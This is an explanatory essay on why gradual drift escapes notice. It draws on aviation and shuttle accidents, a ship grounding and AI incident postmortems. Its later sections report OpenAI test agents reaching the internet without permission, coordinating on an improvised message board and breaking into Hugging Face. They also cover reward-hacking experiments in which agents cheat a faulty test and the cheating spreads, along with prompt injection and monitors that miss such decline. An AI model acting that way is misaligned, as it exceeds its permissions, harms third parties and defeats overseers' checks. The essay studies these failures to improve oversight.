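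People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature chart did. Across experiments with 799 people, the average difference was 0.40 standard deviations, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The result was similar with real records of temperatures and frozen lakes.

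This is good evidence that the lake chart increases the perceived impact of a change, but weaker evidence that it improves detection. Both charts contained the same trend, so higher ratings do not show that people could tell a changing record from a flat one more accurately. Testing that would also require charts with no trend, to count false alarms. People who saw the lake chart even thought that the temperature had changed more, although their chart showed no temperatures, so they seem to have inferred a larger change from the lake.

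Converting measurements to yes or no also discards information. If the readings are normally distributed and the cut-off is in the middle, a statistician needs about 57% more yes-or-no observations than measurements to detect a small shift equally well. This loss did not put the lake chart at a disadvantage because the researchers had matched the correlations.

A yes-or-no chart could still help an overseer who would otherwise compare each week only with the last few. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example marked each week whose error rate was above 5%. They would mark about one week in ten in the first three months of the year and about six in ten in the last three. The cut-off is a fixed baseline, and the marks are easy to count. But a rise from 1% to 2% would hardly show, so the choice of cut-off matters a great deal.

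### Staff turnover and lost records

None of these studies involved teams that oversee machines, so applying the results to such teams is an inference. These teams could forget what was normal much faster than a fishing community does. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, only about a third of those who saw a system's first month will still be there after four years, and a tenth after eight.

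The Harbin survey suggests that time spent with a particular process would matter more than age for noticing changes in it. An engineer with 20 years' experience who joined last month remembers no more of how the system used to behave than a new graduate who joined the same day. Even long service may not be enough, since people in the Black Forest were often wrong about changes during their own adult lives.

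Good records make people's memories less important. Jones reproduces two photographs of fish caught by the same boat in Florida, displayed on the same board in 1957 and 2007. Anyone can compare the two catches without having seen either in person. A team could use a system's early outputs for the same kind of comparison, but if it deletes old logs, or changes how it counts errors without recounting the old ones, later staff will have nothing to compare with.

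An organisation can also make a poor baseline official. In *Recovering what?*, a paper on Britain's national parks, Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill treat this as an institutional form of the syndrome, separate from the personal one. A team that set each year's acceptable error rate from the previous year's average would do much the same, even with complete records and no staff turnover.

People may also assume that a remedy has worked. Jones describes a small study in which people believed some species were increasing after new conservation laws passed, despite no biological evidence of a recovery. A team might make the same mistake after an update meant to stop a slow decline, and pay less attention to the figures that would show whether the update worked.

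## Accident investigations in which a slow change went unnoticed

Accident investigators can often find out from recorders, documents and survivors what people could see while a change was happening, which surveys seldom reveal. In each of the four accidents below, people failed to act in time on a change that built up gradually, though on the aircraft it took only minutes. On two flights, an autopilot cancelled out the effects of the change. On a cruise ship, the officers relied for their position on an instrument that was drifting. At NASA, engineers and managers saw damage to the space shuttle's boosters and came to accept it.

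### How automatic control hides a drift

An automatic controller that works well keeps a reading at its target even as a disturbance grows, which removes the most obvious sign of the disturbance. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that this can "camouflage" a failure until it is too late to control it.

Suppose a steam heater keeps a tank at 70 °C in a room at 20 °C, with the steam valve half open. Scale then builds up in the heater, which loses 5% of its original efficiency every week. The controller opens the valve a little further whenever the tank starts to cool.

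| Week | Heater efficiency | Valve opening | Tank temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 70 °C |
| 4 | 80% | 63% | 70 °C |
| 8 | 60% | 83% | 70 °C |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 70 °C |
| 11 | 45% | 100% | 65 °C |
| 12 | 40% | 100% | 60 °C |

For ten weeks the temperature record is flat, and no statistical method could find the drift in it. Then the valve can open no further, and the temperature at once begins to fall by 5 °C a week. If the valve had stayed half open, the temperature would have fallen by 2.5 °C a week from the start, and an operator would have had plenty of time to notice. (These figures assume that the tank's temperature above the room is proportional to the heat it receives.)

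A chart of the valve opening would show the problem long before week 10. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements of this kind and "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

Something similar could happen in an AI-run process. If software checks every output and makes the AI system redo the ones that fail, the error rate among delivered outputs may stay at 2% while the number of retries doubles. An overseer who sees only the delivered outputs would have no evidence that the system's performance was getting worse.

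### Two autopilots that reached their limits

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on its right wing lost thrust, which pulled the Boeing 747 to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the sequence from the flight recorder.

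| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | close to the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The wheel corresponds to the valve in the tank example, and the bank corresponds to the temperature. At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster. The aircraft rolled right over and fell to about 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

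The crew knew that the engine had failed but not that the autopilot was running out of ways to compensate. Most of the time, the captain's attitude indicator showed the wings level or nearly level, and the heading changed by only about 4° in almost three minutes. The control wheel did show the problem, but the captain didn't regularly check it and his hands were not on it.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. This explains why nobody reacted before 10:13:58, but not why the captain missed what the attitude indicator showed over the next 52 seconds, as the aircraft rolled steadily to the right. By then he was watching the falling airspeed.

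The crew of Comair flight 3272 had much less evidence of a problem. On 9 January 1997, their Embraer turboprop was descending towards Detroit on autopilot when a thin layer of rough ice formed on its wings. The aircraft crashed, killing all 29 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), its performance began to decline four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots may not have been able to see the ice. They were also turning, slowing down and changing engine power. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* suggest that, with the autopilot on, these manoeuvres may have kept them from noticing the gradual decline.

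The clearest sign came at the very end, when the autopilot started a left turn and then began turning the wheel to the right because ice had made the aircraft bank too steeply. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) calls the visual cues subtle and short-lived. They lasted about 15 seconds, and for roughly the first half of that time the wheel moved no more than 10°. The pilots were busy with the low airspeed at the time. At 15:54:24 the autopilot disconnected with the aircraft banked at about 45°, and within two seconds the bank had reached about 140°.

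The NTSB found that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the extra force on the wheel and changed what they were doing. The simulator experiments described earlier give this only weak support, because pilots who flew by hand noticed icing only slightly sooner on average. The NTSB named failures by the Federal Aviation Administration, including inadequate standards for certifying aircraft to fly in icing conditions, as the probable cause, and the crew's decision to fly slowly in those conditions as a contributing factor.

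In a later incident with the same type of aircraft, the pilots of Westair flight 7233 felt a shudder, disconnected the autopilot themselves and recovered after several rolls. This fits the idea that taking control early helps, but it doesn't show that they were more alert than the Comair pilots. According to the NTSB, the Westair flight's airspeed had been below its target for about three and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds on the Comair flight. The Westair pilots had also switched on the wing de-icing equipment.

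### A ship whose position display was drifting

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, its satellite navigation (GPS) receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable had come loose, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed but didn't account for wind and sea. These pushed the ship sideways by about half a nautical mile an hour, while the display kept showing it on course. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was.

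The autopilot's alarm for bad position data sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. But once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same heading and speed. The reference therefore drifted with the position it was meant to check, as with the moving baselines described earlier, and the alarm stayed silent. At the average rate of drift, an alarm that used the ship's true position would have sounded after about 13 minutes.

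The officers made the same mistake when they plotted the ship's position by hand. They marked it on a chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the display. The receiver also showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no satellite position. All the officers understood these labels, but none noticed them during the voyage. Bainbridge had written that operators who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

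A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land and was working when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the systems.

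That evening brought several more chances to discover the error:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo roughly where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the right one. He couldn't confirm which buoy it was by eye because of glare from the setting sun.
- After 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket. The second officer took no action.
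- The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track.
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water directly ahead, and again the second officer took no action.
- Someone had left the depth alarm at zero, its setting for use in port. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

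The officers trusted the display more than the evidence against it, perhaps because the GPS had been reliable for over three years. Noisy data cannot explain this failure, because the position error was far larger than the normal disagreement between the two systems, and the lights and the missing buoy each contradicted the display fairly plainly.

The officers had noticed earlier GPS faults. When signals became unreliable for a few minutes, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The only fault they are known to have missed moved the ship's apparent position smoothly and set off no alarm. One ship's history is not enough to tell whether the smooth movement or the lack of an alarm mattered more, but officers who had come to rely on the alarm had little reason to suspect a fault that did not trigger it.

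### Damage that became acceptable

Before the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, NASA had information about the fault responsible. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings, but engineers who inspected boosters after flights found that it sometimes did.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to accept this damage. The sequence below draws on her account and the 1986 report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

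| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure opened the joint slightly instead of tightening it | NASA kept the design |
| March 1981 | A review before the first flight considered the known weaknesses | Every level of management certified the boosters as an acceptable risk |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring on the second flight | Engineers investigated, and flights continued |
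| February 1984 | Erosion appeared again on the tenth flight | Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material and still seal |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed a primary ring after a launch in cold weather | Managers accepted the risk for the next flights |
| April 1985 | One primary ring had failed to seal, and its backup had eroded | NASA imposed a launch restriction, then waived it for each later flight |
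| January 1986 | Thiokol engineers advised against launching in the cold | Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died |

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In each round, engineers found a departure from what the design allowed, studied it, and concluded that the next flight would be safe. The shuttle then returned, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. At the next review, they compared new damage with what earlier reviews had accepted, not with the original expectation of no erosion. This is like resetting a control chart's baseline to the current level every few observations, except that each reset followed careful technical work. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements, in effect accepting flights with minor erosion.

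In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the damage didn't look like a clear danger signal at the time. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so anomalies were common. After so many apparent warnings without a disaster, the staff had some reason to require stronger evidence before treating an anomaly as a sign of danger.

The presidential commission also reported that O-rings in the main joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights but on more than half of the missions from the tenth onwards, and that nobody had analysed this trend. NASA knew about the individual cases but seems to have missed the change in how often they occurred. A simple chart might have prompted someone to ask what had changed after the ninth flight.

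Scott Snook introduced a related idea, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a book about two US fighter jets that shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. In Snook's account, each unit gradually replaces written rules with habits that suit its own work, which requires no official decision. The habits cause no trouble while units work separately. But each unit still assumes that the others follow the rules, and this becomes dangerous when they suddenly have to depend on one another.

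NASA's reviewers recorded their decisions to accept erosion, so anyone could later read how the standard had changed. Practical drift may leave no record, because nobody decides on it. An AI team that raised its permitted error rate from 2% to 3% at one meeting and to 4% at another would be normalizing deviance, as some critics say AI companies already are. It would be practical drift if two groups of reviewers each began to skim outputs because they assumed the other group was checking them thoroughly.

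### Disputes over Vaughan's explanation

Before Vaughan's 1996 book, the dominant explanation was groupthink, according to the magazine Astronomy. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Others thought managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to stay on schedule. Vaughan rejected this because she found that technical analysis and successful flights had convinced engineers as well as managers that flying was safe. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her description of the process as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

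Vaughan's explanation accounts less well for the engineers who did not accept the damage. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against it. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had emphasized culture instead of power, since what mattered that night was managers' power to overrule engineers.

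Vaughan argues that pressure to launch influenced decisions mostly through assumptions that people at NASA had come to take for granted. Thiokol's engineers had helped to establish that some erosion was acceptable. When they argued that cold made it worse, they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

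Gradual acceptance seems to explain the flights of 1984 and 1985 better than it explains the decision made the night before the Challenger accident. By then, some people had noticed the danger and said so, but they lost the argument. Better detection of the drift might have strengthened their evidence, but they still would have lacked the authority to stop the launch.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

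Investigations start from accidents, so these four cases cannot show how often people miss slow changes, or whether accepting deviations usually leads to disaster. Suppose 60% of organisations have come to tolerate some departure from their own standards, and that this has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find such a departure behind about 60% of accidents, and it would look like a cause each time. To learn whether it was a cause, they would have to search just as hard for departures in organisations that had no accident.

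Accident reports do mention some uneventful cases. The engine that failed on China Airlines flight 006 had also lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude, and the flight continued normally. But the NTSB had reason to look up those flights only because of the accident that followed. Nobody counts the flights on which a pilot notices the wheel creeping to one side and uses the rudder to correct it.

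Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more predictable than did people who didn't know. Hindsight likewise makes it easy to fault the Royal Majesty's chief officer for not doubting the radar echo, which appeared about where and when he expected it, as the right buoy's echo presumably had on earlier voyages. The report has no estimate of how many false alarms an officer would raise by doubting every echo he couldn't confirm by eye.

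Hindsight affects some of these judgments more than others. The Royal Majesty's officers could have found an error of many miles by reading a second instrument on the bridge, and good practice already required them to use more than one source. The Comair pilots had no such instrument. The NTSB used the flight recorder, weather studies, simulations and icing-tunnel tests to work out when the ice began to affect their aircraft.

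## Incident reports and usage data from deployed AI systems

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published postmortems on two periods when Claude worked worse than it should have. Like accident reports, they start from known failures, but they include dates, so we can see who noticed first and how long the company took to find the causes. Both problems came from several sudden faults that affected different parts of the traffic at different times, which made the overall pattern hard to interpret.

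### Three server faults in August and September 2025

The first set of faults was in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

The dates below come from Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025); *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the company's full account; and a list of fixes on FAUN.dev.

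| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault began, affecting about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 |
| 25–26 August | The other two faults began |
| Late August | Anthropic started investigating users' complaints |
| 29 August | The routing fault began to affect more requests, reaching 16% in the worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic removed the cause of the odd characters |
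| 4 September | Anthropic fixed the routing on its own service and removed the third fault from the model Haiku 3.5 |
| 9 September | Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed two faults |
| 12 September | Anthropic removed the third fault from the model Opus 3 |
| 16–18 September | The routing fix reached Google's and Amazon's cloud services |

Users noticed the problem first, and their detailed reports helped Anthropic find the faults. It took Anthropic about three weeks from the start of the routing fault to open an investigation and five weeks to announce a cause. The problem had at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

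Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline in Claude's response quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final answer can miss such mistakes, though a user watching the work may see them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A fault that affects a small share of requests hardly changes the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of answers are normally wrong, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes all of those answers wrong. The overall error rate rises only to about 5.8%. Even someone who knew the normal rate exactly would need to check about 9,500 answers to have a 95% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

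Some users had much stronger evidence because once the system had sent one of their requests to the wrong server, it tended to send their next requests there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. For the worst affected, the change would have been large and sudden, which may be why users noticed it before the company did.

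Several faults that begin suddenly at different times can together look like one gradual decline. If one fault spoils 1% of answers from the first week, another spoils 3% from the fourth and a third spoils 6% from the sixth, the total climbs from 1% to 4% to 10%. With some noise added, few people would see three separate steps. An investigator who looked for one cause with one starting date would not find it.

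### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three deliberate changes, one of which contained a bug.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
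| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Because of a bug, the deletion repeated at every turn, and Claude became forgetful |
| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Claude wrote worse code |

Users began complaining soon after the first change. Anthropic started investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The last fix came 47 days after the first change, and the nature of the decline changed twice in that time.

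Anthropic's tests of the first change had already shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, and the company told users about the change, so this was not really a failure to notice. Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept the loss in return for faster answers. Most users kept the lower setting even after the company added several reminders that they could change it. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may not have noticed a difference.

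The bug in the second change was harder to find. It passed several human and automated code reviews, and it appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to discover and confirm the cause. According to InfoQ (2026), internal testing failed partly because employees and customers were using different versions of the product.

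The third change, an added instruction to the model, showed no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. After its release, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions. More employees will use the same version as the public. After a trial period, the company will gradually release any change that might make a model less intelligent. These measures should catch more of the sudden faults that appear at release. Regularly testing the public product and comparing the results with a fixed early baseline would also make it easier to find a slow drift that no release caused.

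### How large a test needs to be

A 3-point drop can easily escape a test of ordinary size. Suppose a test has 500 items and a model normally passes 70% of them. The standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

If someone runs the test before and after a change, with different items each time, both scores vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of a single score, or 2.9 points, so a 3-point drop is only about one standard error. Even if nothing had changed, the second score would be at least 3 points lower about 15% of the time.

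To detect a real 3-point drop 95% of the time with 5% false alarms, the test would need about 5,000 items before the change and another 5,000 after it.

Using the same items both times can make the test much more sensitive, because differences in item difficulty cancel out. Suppose the model now fails 25 items it used to pass and passes 10 it used to fail, for a net loss of 15 items, or 3 points. If the change had no effect, the 35 items would split about evenly, and the net loss would have a standard error of √35, or about 6 items. The same 3-point drop is now about two and a half standard errors.

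Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten separate tests like the first one, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will show a drop of 3 points when nothing has changed. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the size of the test that showed the 3% drop or the number of other tests that showed none. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing one instruction also had little downside, so the company had good reason to act on fairly weak evidence.

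### Complaints that nobody could confirm

Users also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose a million people each give an AI system 20 tasks a week, and it fails one task in ten at random. In any week, about 11,000 of them will see it fail at least six times, when the average is two. If one in a hundred of these people posts a complaint, about 110 complaints will appear each week about an unchanged system.

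OpenAI investigated repeated complaints that Codex, its programming agent, was getting worse. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no conclusive large problem that would explain a steady decline, but had found several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour over time. Some of these shifts were encouraged by new features, including compaction, which shortens the record of a long conversation so that work can continue.

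The result is hard to score as a hit or a false alarm because users may have correctly noticed worse performance but wrongly assumed the model had changed. Someone who comes to trust a programming agent may give it harder work, and it will then fail more often even if its ability stays the same. Users may also become stricter, as people did in the dot experiments when blue dots became rare.

In May 2026, complaints about worse performance quickly led to a fix. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of the Codex team acknowledged the complaints on 15 May and announced the next day that the team had fixed two problems that could explain a decline over about 48 hours. OpenAI didn't describe the problems or publish a postmortem, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decline they caused.

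Other complaints remain unresolved. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person went back to older models for some work and later could not tell whether the problem had been fixed. Without a record of the same tasks done before and after, that person had little evidence beyond an impression.

People can also notice a real decline and give the wrong reason for it. In 2025, some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. The company denied this and blamed the server faults alone. No published count covers both confirmed and unconfirmed complaints, so we can't calculate users' false-alarm rate.

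### How approvals and interruptions change with experience

Unlike complaints, usage data include people who didn't think anything was wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions to see how people supervise agents. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically.

| | New users | Experienced users |
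|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The first row compares newcomers with people who have completed about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder. A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Experienced users rely on automatic approval more, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic concludes that they change their method, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Habituation could also explain the higher rate of automatic approval, but users who had simply stopped paying attention should interrupt less often.

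This is plausible, though part of the increase may be automatic, because users who have turned approval off can't stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than people who soon gave up.

People can also reasonably supervise an AI system less when its work improves. Among Anthropic employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. To show habituation, researchers would need to know whether people had become worse at stopping harmful actions.

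An approval rate has the same limitation. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. If five of every 100 requests were harmful, the rate would be 93% whether a user's seven refusals included all five harmful requests or none of them. In the earlier survey of software practitioners, a third said they had become less careful about such requests. This is more direct evidence of habituation, but it is self-reported.

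Supervision can also change gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. After mid-January, these stretches became somewhat shorter.

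The study did not test whether users would notice an agent getting worse. The faults of spring 2026 could be used to test this, because Anthropic knows when each one began and which users it affected. If affected users interrupted the agent more often after those dates than other users did, they probably noticed at least some of the bad results, but this would not show whether they had also noticed a trend.

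### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI companies (quoted in Willison, 2025). He argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable when it is not, and increasingly let the models take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing bad happens, he says, so the companies relax their precautions or drop human oversight.

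Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. A company may go a long time without a successful attack because its defences are good or because nobody has seriously tried, and he thinks companies confuse the two.

An agent's past success can justify supervising it less closely than a new agent, but only if its future tasks resemble its past ones. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate on similar tasks is probably below about 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a week, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 serious failures a week. Past success is much weaker evidence that an agent will resist prompt injection than that it will avoid ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can choose a task that the agent handles badly.

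Another objection to Rehberger's argument is that many AI products, unlike the shuttle's O-rings, had no fixed standard to depart from. A company that never promised human review of every action has not obviously broken a rule by reviewing fewer actions. The argument would be stronger with records of companies that set a safety limit, exceeded it and then raised it.

Usage data are also less alarming than his essay. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic made these estimates itself, with Claude's help. They are averages, so they don't rule out a small number of dangerous uses. Because they cover only one period, they also can't show whether safeguards are weakening.

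### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop.

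About six weeks before the main intrusion on 11 July, an internal team first saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The problem may also have been building up in training. During one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their normal tools failed, and sometimes received rewards for it.

The staff had noticed individual signs but did not treat them as reasons to stop. One would expect this from Rehberger's argument, but it could also have been an ordinary mistake about a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight makes the early signals look clearer. Judging the 27 June decision would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

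We also don't know exactly how long OpenAI took to notice the attack itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did, but its scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the agents seem to have spent several days on the open internet before anyone intervened, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role about ten days after the intrusion.

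### Problems that build up among agents

When many agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a small fault could spread or grow. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, calls this kind of gradual decline "agent drift". Agents might move away from the original task, coordinate less well or develop strategies that nobody intended.

In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath sometimes mentions financial-services applications and observation periods of 18 months, which makes the results sound like field data, but these figures don't come from deployed systems. The simulation can't show how common agent drift is, only what would follow from its assumptions.

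The paper's proposed monitor is more useful. It combines 12 measures, such as how consistently agents answer similar questions and how often people have to correct them, and compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions. Because this baseline is fixed, it would not shift along with a slow decline. But 20 interactions is a small sample, and an unrepresentative baseline could cause many false alarms, as with the control charts described earlier.

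*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents running on real AI models worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

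Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours from the previous round. On the first problem, in networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose every round, from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

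Honest code failed the faulty test, so the pass rate rose steadily as cheating spread. An overseer who watched only the test results would have mistaken this for improvement. An overseer who read ten submissions at random would have had about a 69% chance of seeing at least one that cheated when 11% of agents were cheating, and about a 97% chance when 30% were, but would still have had to recognise the cheating.

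These experiments don't show that cheating builds up the same way in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily.

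These experiments suggest that the timing of a warning matters. After an honest agent warned its teammates about a cheat, 20% of them went on to cheat if the system had not labelled it, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. No people monitored the agents, so the experiments don't show how soon an overseer would notice.
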